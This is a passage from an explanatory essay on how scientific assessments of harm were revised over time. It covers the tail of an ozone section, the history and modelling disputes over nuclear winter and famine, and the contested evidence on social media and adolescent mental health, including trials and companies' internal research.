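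|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | 1950s–60s | 1950s–60s |
| First credible warning | 1974 | 1984–85 |
| Acceptance | 1976 | 1987–88 |
| First binding restriction | 1978 (US spray cans) | 1989 (Montreal freeze) |

The 1976 date is the most debatable. The National Research Council accepted then that CFCs could cause a serious loss, but it forecast about half the loss that Rowland and Molina had, and by 1984 its forecast was much lower still. If acceptance means accepting a measured loss outside Antarctica, the date is 1988. The first warning of the hole could be either Chubachi's poster or Farman's paper. The treaty was signed in 1987, before most scientists had agreed on the hole's cause.

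## Nuclear winter: a climate effect recognised 38 years after Hiroshima

In 1983, scientists published the first temperature estimates for a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause. The United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads by then. No nuclear winter has ever been observed, so the upward revision rests on models. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause famine or no detectable cooling.

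### What scientists counted before 1982

In March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT) at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout from the test exposed people on Rongelap, more than 150 kilometres downwind, to serious doses of radiation, and for some years fallout was the main long-range worry. In 1958 an adviser to President Eisenhower warned him that nobody knew what a nuclear war would do to the weather or crops, as Robock, Xia and Mian (2026) recount in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*.

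The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to a 1985 report, lists the studies that followed. A broad survey in 1965 included fires and noted that very severe effects were possible, but it lacked the data to make a convincing case. Other researchers studied the dust that ground-level explosions would throw up. In the early 1970s attention turned to ozone, because a nuclear fireball heats the air enough for nitrogen and oxygen to combine into gases that destroy ozone in the stratosphere.

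The National Research Council assessed all this in 1975 for a war of 10,000 megatons. It found that the northern hemisphere might lose 30–70% of its ozone. Dust would probably cause no more than the slight cooling that followed Krakatau's eruption in 1883, though the council said this was very uncertain. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had requested the study, explained the reasoning in *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. Such a war would blast loose about twice as much material as Krakatau did, and no eruption had caused a worldwide catastrophe. But the agency also said the cooling could range from negligible to a few degrees, and that a fall of 1°C would end commercial wheat growing in Canada.

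The 1975 study left out smoke. The comparison with volcanoes made this easy to overlook, because eruptions do not produce soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly. In 1979, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *The Effects of Nuclear War* that the study's conclusions still held, except for some new knowledge about ozone.

### Why American planners left out fire

American war planners knew that nuclear weapons start fires, but they calculated only the damage from blast. The historian Lynn Eden explains why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004). *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) contains declassified documents that support much of her account.

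Eden argues that Air Force analysts learned during the Second World War to think of bombing as blast, and that each later step reinforced the habit. They built a numerical system for predicting which structures a blast would destroy, and refined it with nuclear tests. Before a test in 1953, the testers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that they could photograph what the blast did to it. Eden says that, as a "very conservative" estimate, fire would double the damage from modern weapons. Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* reports that her book puts the reach of a firestorm at two to five times that of the blast.

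In 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, and George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, complained that the first national war plan ignored fire and therefore assigned too many weapons to each target. The planning staff replied in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur" and were too unpredictable to plan around. The physicist Harold Brode later developed a method for predicting fire damage, and argued in 1983 that it could be as reliable as the method for blast. In the early 1990s the planning staff's deputy director cancelled the research. He told Eden that fire was "gravy", since it could only add to the damage from an attack.

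The physicist Peter Zimmerman thought Eden had mistaken ordinary bureaucracy for a conspiracy. In a review of *Whole World on Fire*, Zimmerman (2005) argued that nobody could compute mass fires reliably until the 1980s, so planners used blast, which they could calculate. He added in a later exchange of letters, *Book Review on Fire*, that the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests had ended large experiments. In the same exchange, Brode also doubted that there had been a conspiracy, but he agreed with Eden that early planning might have been different if the government had put as much effort into fire as into blast. He recalled that the surveyors sent to Hiroshima and Nagasaki had complained that fire damage interfered with measuring blast damage.

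Zimmerman's reply accounts well for the 1950s, but less well for the decision to stop the research once a method existed. The planners were also partly responsible for the lack of a method. Eden writes about damage to targets, not climate, but estimates of smoke require the same information about what burns in a bombed city and how much.

### From detonation to famine

Nuclear winter requires a chain of events:

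1. **Fuel burns.** The flash ignites curtains, furniture and paper over a wide area, and the blast breaks gas lines and furnaces. The fires may merge into a firestorm, in which winds blow inwards from all sides and feed a central column of rising air.
2. **The fires make soot.** Smoke is a mixture, and its black carbon, or soot, absorbs the most light. Oil and plastics produce more of it than wood does.
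3. **The soot rises.** Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Soot that gets above most of the weather absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. In the stratosphere, where there is no rain, it can stay for years.
4. **Less sunlight reaches the ground.**
5. **The surface cools.** Land cools within days and the oceans more slowly. Rainfall also decreases.
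6. **Crops fail.** Growing seasons get shorter, and plants have less light and water.

The fourth step is not proportional. The share of direct sunlight that passes through smoke is e^(−τ), where the optical depth τ increases with the amount of smoke overhead. That share is 37% at an optical depth of 1, 5% at 3 and 0.7% at 5. Some scattered light also reaches the ground. Once the sky is nearly dark, more smoke adds little to the initial cooling but takes longer to clear.

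### The first smoke calculations

Two lines of inquiry led scientists to consider smoke. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by raising dust that blocked the sun. This led a member of the National Research Council to ask whether nuclear explosions could do the same, and a panel met in December 1981 to discuss dust. Meanwhile, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences had invited Paul Crutzen and John Birks to write about the atmosphere for a study of nuclear war. Crutzen was an atmospheric chemist who later shared a Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina for work on ozone.

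Crutzen and Birks (1982), in *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War*, considered wars of 5,750 and 10,000 megatons. They calculated that forest fires lasting two months would put 200–400 million tonnes of particles over half of the northern hemisphere. The particles would reduce noon summer sunlight at the ground by a factor of 2 to 150. They did not calculate temperatures.

Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan (1983) were the first to do so, in *Nuclear winter*, a paper known by its authors' initials as TTAPS. They studied wars of 100 to 25,000 megatons. Their main case, at 5,000 megatons, produced about 225 million tonnes of smoke, more than half of it from cities and suburbs. Within weeks, land temperatures in the northern hemisphere fell to about −23°C, a drop of some 35°C in the middle of continents. They estimated that heat from the oceans would reduce this drop by about 30%. In their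 model, a 100-megaton attack on city centres alone cooled the land almost as much as the main case.

These temperatures came from a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. It left out the winds that would spread the smoke unevenly and the oceans that would warm the land, and it represented only crudely how rain removes smoke. But the assessment changed from 1975 mainly because the new one included smoke, and better models have not reversed that change.

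### The milder results of the mid-1980s

The Department of Defense asked the National Research Council to check the claim. In *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), the council's committee took a war of 6,500 megatons as its baseline. It assumed that fire would consume three-quarters of the fuel in burning urban areas, that 1–6% of this would become smoke, and that processes in the rising plume would remove half of the smoke early. It estimated 180 million tonnes of smoke in the baseline and 20 to 650 million across all its cases.

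Newer three-dimensional models suggested that such a war in summer could cool the continents by 10–25°C. A winter war might cause little change in the northern temperate zone, where sunlight is already weak at that time of year. The committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects on much of the northern temperate zone, but said it could not confidently endorse any particular number. It also concluded that attacking city centres with a small part of the arsenals could produce nearly as much smoke as its baseline war. In *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, a memo to colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Knox (1984) thought the committee had understated the uncertainty about smoke from fires.

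An international assessment, summarised in SCOPE's *Executive Summary*, found similar temperatures. Other researchers estimated that 10 to 100 times less would burn around rural targets than earlier studies had assumed, although critics questioned some of the researchers' assumptions. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research wrote that temperatures after a war in July would be more like autumn than winter. A sudden autumn in July would still ruin a harvest, although the phrase "nuclear autumn" can make it sound harmless.

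Research on nuclear winter had almost stopped by the early 1990s. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) attributes this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to the lack of practical policy responses and the mixing of science with politics.

### The revival and the Los Alamos result

In 2007 some of the original researchers used modern climate models to study a much smaller war. Toon and colleagues assumed that India and Pakistan would each be hit by 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres of a densely populated city, as at Hiroshima, with about 11 tonnes of fuel per resident. Alan Robock and colleagues then simulated the effect of 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. In their model, the world cooled by 1.25°C and rainfall fell by 10%, with effects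 lasting about ten years. When they modelled a war between the United States and Russia that released 150 million tonnes of soot, the world cooled by 7–8°C for several years.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied a similar regional war, but simulated the fires themselves. Most of the soot stayed below 12 kilometres, roughly the top of the layer where weather occurs. Only 0.20–0.24 million tonnes went higher, and the effect on temperature was not statistically significant. When they put 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere instead, the simulated climate cooled by up to 2°C. The two groups therefore largely agree about the effect of a given amount of high-altitude soot, but disagree about how much would rise that high.

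| Study | War | Smoke or soot (million tonnes) | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | 225 (smoke) | up to about 35°C inland |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 megatons | 180 (smoke) | 10–25°C on land in summer |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | United States and Russia | 150 (soot) | 7–8°C worldwide |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | India and Pakistan | 5 (soot) | 1.25°C worldwide |
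| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | India and Pakistan | 0.20–0.24 (soot above 12 km) | not significant |

The first two rows are for land and the next two are averages over the whole planet, including the oceans, so the 2007 figure for a large war does not simply mean milder cooling than the 1983 one. The cooling in the 2007 estimate also lasts for years instead of months.

Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos group had simulated the wrong kind of fire, because it had modelled the fuel on a generic American suburb. The attack would hit dense South Asian cities, where a firestorm was more likely. In 2020 a team at Livermore ran its own fire simulations. Scouras and colleagues report that the smoke in these simulations rose higher than in earlier studies and cooled the climate more than the Los Alamos group had found, but for less time than Robock's colleagues had predicted.

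Real fires provide only partial tests. When Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, Carl Sagan was among those who warned that the smoke might rise high enough to harm agriculture in Asia. The smoke darkened the Gulf but mostly stayed low. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in western Canada rose from 12 to about 23 kilometres in two months by absorbing sunlight, which confirmed that smoke can rise this way, but there was far too little of it to cool the planet noticeably. American air raids burned 69 Japanese cities in 1945, and Robock and Zambri (2018) could not distinguish any resulting cooling from natural variation.

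### How a few uncertain factors multiply

An example with illustrative numbers shows how two competent groups can get such different answers. If a hundred bombs each burn 13 square kilometres, for a total of 1,300 square kilometres, the amount of soot in the stratosphere depends on four factors.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square kilometre (tonnes) | 20,000 | 57,000 | 160,000 |
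| Share of the fuel that burns | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| Share of burned fuel that becomes soot | 1% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Share of soot that reaches the stratosphere | 10% | 28% | 80% |
| **Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes)** | **0.013** | **0.25** | **5.0** |

In the high column, for example, 1,300 × 160,000 gives 208 million tonnes of fuel. All of it burns, 3% becomes soot, and 80% of that soot, about 5 million tonnes, rises.

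No factor differs more than eightfold between the low and high columns, but multiplying them makes the totals differ 384-fold. The high total matches that of Robock's regional war, and the middle total is close to the Los Alamos result. The fuel loads are realistic. 1979 figures from the Office of Technology Assessment work out at about 10,000 tonnes per square kilometre for an American suburb, 24,000 for a district of brick row houses and 156,000 for Hamburg, which had a firestorm in 1943. Experts thought a firestorm needed about 39,000.

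The first and last of the four factors probably rise together, because denser fuel makes a fire more intense and a more intense fire lifts its soot higher. Very large and very small amounts of soot are therefore more likely than they would be if the factors were independent. Because the estimate has a long upper tail, the average amount is well above the median.

### From cooling to famine

Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues estimated in 2020 that 5 million tonnes of soot would reduce the world's production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year, a much larger drop than any recorded natural variation in those crops. Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, combined models of climate, crops, fisheries and livestock for 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot. They estimated that more than five billion people could die in the largest case. Robock and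 colleagues now estimate about six billion deaths in that case, and say that smaller wars could threaten one to two billion people with famine.

These totals depend on assumptions about how people would respond. In the calculation behind the six billion, international trade stops, people waste no food, and they eat half of the livestock in the first year and half of the animals' feed. Each country gives enough food to as many people as it can support, and everyone else counts as starving. Dividing the food this way lowers the death toll, because equal shares could leave everyone short. The end of trade raises it. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each, and one can feed 150 million while the other can feed 50 million. If trade between them stops, 50 million people starve who could otherwise have been fed.

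Researchers linked to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit, argue that most of these deaths would be avoidable. Rivers and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine in abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios*, accept that the cooling would be severe. They calculate that the world could still feed its people if countries kept trading, moved hardy crops to warmer places and quickly expanded production of foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas.

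That is a good argument that mass starvation is not physically inevitable. But avoiding it would depend on governments cooperating and factories being converted in the months after a nuclear war, and nobody has tried either. The main grain exporters might also be at war or have lost their own harvests. The high estimates also leave out the loss of fertiliser, fuel and transport, as well as fallout and damage from ultraviolet light. The number of deaths is therefore even less certain than the amount of soot.

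### What the National Academies concluded in 2025

Congress ordered a new review in its defence bill for 2021. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), contains no modelling of its own, does not estimate the cooling or deaths from any war, and omits the direct effects of fallout. It describes four plausible wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations, for other researchers to model.

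The National Academies committee mainly found gaps in knowledge. Nobody has good data on how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how much soot the fires emit or how much of it rain removes. The committee added that many previous studies had assumed far larger wars than present stockpiles allow, and that countries would be more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. This lowers the estimated climate effect of a large war for reasons unrelated to climate science. The world now has roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons, a small fraction of the Cold War peak.

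Robock and colleagues cite the review as support for the view that smoke from a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. They write that the question is "no longer whether" severe environmental effects could occur. That is a fair claim about what is possible, and the 1985 committee had already accepted it. But the review did not settle the dispute with Los Alamos, and its list of unknowns includes nearly everything the two sides disagree about.

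In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority to set up an expert panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel's report, the first UN study of the subject in 35 years, is due in 2027.

### Interests on both sides

Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, and the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Department of Defense, paid for the 1985 report. The department told Congress that year that the climate findings only strengthened the case for deterrence, and accused the Soviet Union of using them for propaganda. More recently, some strategists have argued that too much attention to the humanitarian effects could weaken deterrence by suggesting that the United States would hesitate to use its weapons. According to Robock and colleagues, no key federal agency now funds research on these effects.

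The researchers who warn of nuclear winter also have interests in policy and funding. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) used the results to argue for deep cuts in arsenals. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded much of the recent work on food and ecosystems. Robock and his co-authors ask Congress to support more research. Zia Mian's programme at Princeton and scientific advisers to the treaty banning nuclear weapons helped persuade the UN to create its panel.

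Neither side's interests determined all of its results. Turco, Toon and Birks sat on the Pentagon-funded committee, and Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found a larger effect than Los Alamos. Both sides have published their methods, so other scientists can check the assumptions about fuel and fire directly.

### The four dates

| | Cooling from smoke |
|---|---|
| Wide deployment | 1950s |
| First credible warning | 1982 |
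| Acceptance | 1985 as a possibility; the size is still disputed |
| First binding restriction | none on these grounds |

The 1963 test ban was a response to fallout. Robock and colleagues say that fear of nuclear winter helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to reduce their arsenals, but the two leaders also had other reasons. No treaty limits weapons based on how much smoke their use could produce. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

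There is no proper revision factor because the 1975 study estimated cooling from dust, while the 1983 paper estimated cooling mostly from smoke, and for a war of a different size. Scientists took only about three years to accept that smoke might matter once someone had thought of it. Most of the delay came earlier, in the decades when nobody had calculated what the smoke would do.

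## Social media: a disputed upward revision

Researchers can study the effects of social media directly, unlike those of nuclear winter. Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok let people create profiles and post material for others, and most use software to choose what each user sees. More than half of the world's people use social media, and researchers have published thousands of studies of its effects. They still disagree about whether it has damaged the mental health of a generation of teenagers, and they argue most about depression and anxiety.

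### What people expected in the 2000s

Officials first worried about strangers and bullies. In 2008 MySpace, then a leading social network, and the attorneys general of 49 American states set up a task force on children's online safety. The task force concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by other children, were the most common threats. It did not estimate how many children might become depressed through ordinary use.

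Early research on ordinary use was fairly encouraging. In 2007 Nicole Ellison, Charles Steinfield and Cliff Lampe surveyed 286 students at Michigan State University. Heavier Facebook users reported stronger social ties, and students with low self-esteem seemed to benefit most. In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues had linked home internet use to loneliness and depression in Pittsburgh households, but most of the bad effects disappeared when they followed the same people for longer. Someone in 2007 therefore had reasonable grounds to discount a similar warning.

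In 2011 an American Academy of Pediatrics report told doctors to watch for "Facebook depression" among teenagers, but it also listed benefits such as keeping up with friends. None of these sources gave a figure for the total harm, so there is no baseline for calculating a revision factor.

### The case for a large harm

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, argued in her 2017 book *iGen* that smartphones and social media caused a sudden decline in American teenagers' mental health from about 2012. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, extended the argument to other countries in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), where he also blamed the loss of unsupervised play. Haidt and Rausch (2026) give the fullest recent version in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report that they openly present as the case against social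 media. They ask separately whether social media is safe for teenagers who use it today and whether its spread caused the decline of the 2010s. They admit that its role in the decline is harder to prove.

The argument that social media caused the decline in young people's mental health starts with timing. The number of Americans aged 18–23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, while teenagers were moving their social lives onto phones. The match is not exact, since teenage suicides began to rise around 2008, before most teenagers had smartphones.

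The decline also appeared in many countries at once. In an international survey of 15-year-olds, average life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. A national recession or a change in one country's schools could not easily explain changes in so many countries.

Girls seem to suffer more than boys. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five hours or more a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. The ratio for girls alone was 2.65, slightly higher than the ratio for girls who slept less than seven hours a night. About a quarter of the girls used social media that much, compared with a tenth of the boys. But the survey measured use and depression at the same time, so it can't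 show which came first.

### Small correlations and reversed causation

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, two psychologists in Britain, replied with much larger data sets. In 2019 they analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. This corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.06, since the share of variation is the square of the correlation. A 2022 review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues put the correlation between social media use and overall well-being at 0.01.

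Haidt and Rausch object that these analyses combine things that should be separate, such as television and Instagram, boys and girls, or depression and sense of purpose. Hancock's own correlations were 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety, which are still small, accounting for 1.7% and 3.2% of the variance.

But the share of variation is a poor measure of how much harm something does. Suppose that a tenth of teenagers are heavy users and that 20% of them are depressed, against 10% of everyone else. Heavy use then accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who is depressed. If the link is causal, however, heavy use is responsible for one in 11 cases of depression, which would be many teenagers in a large country. The sceptics' better argument is that the link may not be causal.

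The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in Nature in 2024 that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Researchers can test which comes first by following the same people over time. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 6,595 American adolescents in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. They also cite two analyses of another large American cohort, one finding that increases in use came before increases in depression and the other that earlier problems did not predict later use. But Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more symptoms a year later.

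Better statistics may not settle whether social media use causes depression, because something else, such as trouble at home, could cause both. When researchers ran a large experiment and then applied the usual non-experimental methods to the same data, those methods gave results that were wrong in unpredictable directions.

The evidence across countries is also mixed. In their summary of the World Happiness Report, De Neve, Helliwell and Layard (2026) note that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago. Elsewhere, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common. The Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a review of the same volume, adds that Americans' heavier use explains only a little of the gap between the United States and Britain. Other influences may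 matter more. According to CommBox's *World Happiness Report 2026*, for girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from heavy to light social media use. But belonging isn't a fully separate cause, since a girl whose classmates exclude her online may also feel that she doesn't belong at school.

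### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, avoided many of these problems by using Facebook's gradual rollout. The site started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to one group of colleges after another until September 2006, when it admitted the general public. The researchers matched Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health.

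Their method compares changes in depression rather than levels. Suppose depression rises by five percentage points at colleges that have just got Facebook and by three points over the same months at colleges that don't have it yet. The method attributes only the extra two points to Facebook. This removes the effects of permanent differences between the colleges and of anything that affected all students equally. The method still assumes that depression would have changed by the same amount in both groups if neither had got Facebook.

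Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, comparable to a little over one point on an IQ scale. The researchers say this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression by two percentage points, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at most risk, and it grew with time on the platform. Students who lived off campus or belonged to no fraternity or sorority also did worse than others. Braghieri and his co-authors think Facebook gave these students more chances to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers. In support, they found that students came to believe their peers drank more, but did not change their beliefs about other drugs, which rarely appeared on Facebook.

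They also calculated that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. This estimate rests on what they call relatively strong assumptions and is much weaker than the rest of the paper. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a critique on a statistics blog, points out that Facebook at that time had no content feed or general photo sharing. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm students' mental health, but it provides little evidence of how much harm Instagram or TikTok does to a 13-year-old.

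### Paying people to quit

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. In 2020 they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Because both groups were asked to quit for a time, people were less likely to report feeling better just because they thought they should.

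The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The Instagram benefit seemed to come mainly from women under 25, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The average psychological treatment, by comparison, improves emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations.

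Most of the time people saved by not using Facebook went to other apps on their phones, as did all the time saved by not using Instagram. So the experiment mainly compared each platform with other phone apps, rather than with time away from the phone. It included no teenagers. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

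### Two readings of the same trials

In many smaller trials, researchers have asked people to cut down on social media or quit, usually for one to three weeks. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies in 2025 and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, with a range of −0.018 to 0.197. Because the range included zero, he concluded that the experiments undermined the claim that using less social media would improve adolescents' mental health.

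Other researchers split the studies in his data by length. In those that lasted less than a week, people who gave up social media felt worse (an effect size of 0.175), perhaps because they missed it. In longer studies, they felt better (0.156). Also in 2025, Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and found benefits for depression (0.19) and anxiety (0.28).

| Study | What changed | Effect on mental health (standard deviations) |
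|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | Facebook arrived at a college | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Five more weeks off Facebook | 0.060 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Five more weeks off Instagram | 0.041 better, not significant after correction |
| Ferguson, 2025 | Less use, 27 studies | 0.088 better, range includes zero |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2025 | Less use, 32 trials | 0.19 (depression) and 0.28 (anxiety) better |

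The critics of Ferguson's analysis have a reasonable objection, since nobody would test a depression treatment by averaging its effects on the second day and in the third week. But anyone who chooses how to split the data after seeing it can usually find a split that supports their view. Participants in these trials also know whether they have quit, and many have read that quitting is good for them, so their expectations could affect the results. The very large experiment that tried to reduce this problem found a smaller effect than Burnell's average.

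Even a small average effect can move many people past a cut-off, as with lead and IQ. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of seven, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people score that low. If everyone's score rises by 0.22 standard deviations, the share falls to 5.0%, a drop of about a third. If scores rise by only 0.060 standard deviations, the effect found in the large Facebook experiment, the share falls to 6.8%, a drop of about a ninth. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes everyone gains equally. If most of the gain goes to people who were never close to 41, hardly anyone rises above the cut-off.

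### Why a trial of individuals can miss an effect on the whole group

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that these trials don't test Twenge and Haidt's claim, which is about the effects of a whole generation joining social media and staying for years. The trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks after years of use, while everyone around her keeps using it.

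An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that Alice's score for depressive symptoms is

10 + 1 (if she uses social media) + 3 × (the share of her schoolmates who use it).

When everyone at her school uses social media, a hypothetical student scores 14 on a scale where higher scores are worse. If she quits alone, she scores 13, so a trial would find a benefit of one point. If the whole school quits, she scores 10, a benefit of four points. A survey comparing users with non-users at her school would also find only the one-point difference. If being the only one offline makes her lonely and adds 1.5 points, the trial would find that quitting is bad for her, even though the whole school would still be better off without social media.

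Felton writes that after Alice quits, her friends might still affect her by showing her posts when they meet, passing on their own anxiety, or no longer meeting in person at all. The effects of joining may also last after she quits. If she began comparing herself with influencers at 12, three weeks off at 16 may not break the habit. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found in 2022 that the link between social media use and lower life satisfaction was strongest for girls at 11–13 and for boys at 14–15. Almost none of the trials included children of those ages. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes newer Australian research suggesting that the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access.

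This is a strong reply to anyone who treats small trial results as proof that social media did not cause the decline. But Felton says he is not endorsing the whole hypothesis, and the argument is not evidence that the group effect is large. Mass adoption could also bring benefits that one person's decision doesn't affect, such as pressure on companies to remove harmful material.

Researchers can measure group effects by assigning whole schools, villages or circles of friends to quit together. Felton thinks this design could also help with questions about generative AI. He cites one such trial, an unpublished paper by Nicholas Kuipers, Deni Irvani and Saiful Mujani, which suggests that the effect per person is larger when people quit together, although only about a third of the participants' contacts whom the researchers asked to quit did so. Yaputra (2026), in *Survey Reveals Impact of Social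 Media on Mental Health*, probably describes the same experiment, reporting that Princeton University and the polling firm SMRC studied 1,502 social media users in 30 Indonesian provincial capitals. SMRC's *Media sosial berdampak buruk terhadap kesehatan mental* (2026) claims that quitting restores users' mental health, but all of the participants were adults.

Economists have found another sign that social media users affect each other. The Becker Friedman Institute version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports an experiment with about 1,000 American students. Users wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram if others stayed on. If the other students were also going to quit, users would pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. In the published version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues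 (2025) conclude that many active users would prefer the platforms not to exist. The experiment measured what students want and did not measure depression.

The college study also captured group effects, because Facebook reached nearly the whole student body at once. Its estimate of 0.085 is not much larger than those from trials of individuals. This is some evidence against a very large group effect, though students in 2005 could not yet use Facebook on smartphones.

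### Two official reviews in one year

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people. He wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for them, and warned of a "profound risk" of harm. He relied partly on research that found heavy users had twice the risk of later mental health problems. The next year he asked Congress to require a warning label.

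In December 2023 a committee of the National Academies reported that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, cited the report in his defence at a Senate hearing a few weeks later.

The two conclusions are compatible because Murthy looked for proof of safety and the committee looked for proof of harm on a national scale, and neither found what they were looking for. But reviewers in this field also read very different research. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three high-profile reports on the subject and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

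### What the companies' own research found

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of pages of internal documents. In one study, about a third of teenage girls said that Instagram made their body image problems worse, while 22% said that it helped. Facebook replied that the researchers had asked only girls who already had body image problems. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including anxiety and loneliness, more of the affected girls said that Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both points are fair, but people's own reports of whether a product helps or harms them are weak evidence in either direction.

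Arturo Béjar, another former employee, disclosed a more informative survey of over 200,000 Instagram users. Of those aged 13–15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past seven days. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to 39 million American teenagers and get 5.7 million a week. The correct product is 5.1 million, and even that assumes the rate for Instagram users aged 13–15 holds for everyone aged 10–19 on any platform. The true number is probably lower, but even a fifth of 5.1 million would be very large.

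In 2022, Snapchat's staff knew of about 10,000 monthly reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's sexual images. They thought most victims did not report it. Outsiders could not count such incidents themselves.

Court filings in November 2025 revealed a 2020 Meta experiment called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and, in internal documents, dismissed the result as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative" about the company, meaning that participants had expected to feel better. One employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to the conduct of tobacco companies. Meta told Reuters that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

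The flaw Meta describes is real and affects most published trials too, but it was a good reason to run a better experiment. The result was also close to what academics had already published, so hiding it probably delayed knowledge less than withholding the figures on sexual advances and sextortion did. Most of what the public knows about these documents comes from lawyers who were suing the companies and chose which passages to quote.

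### The Los Angeles verdict

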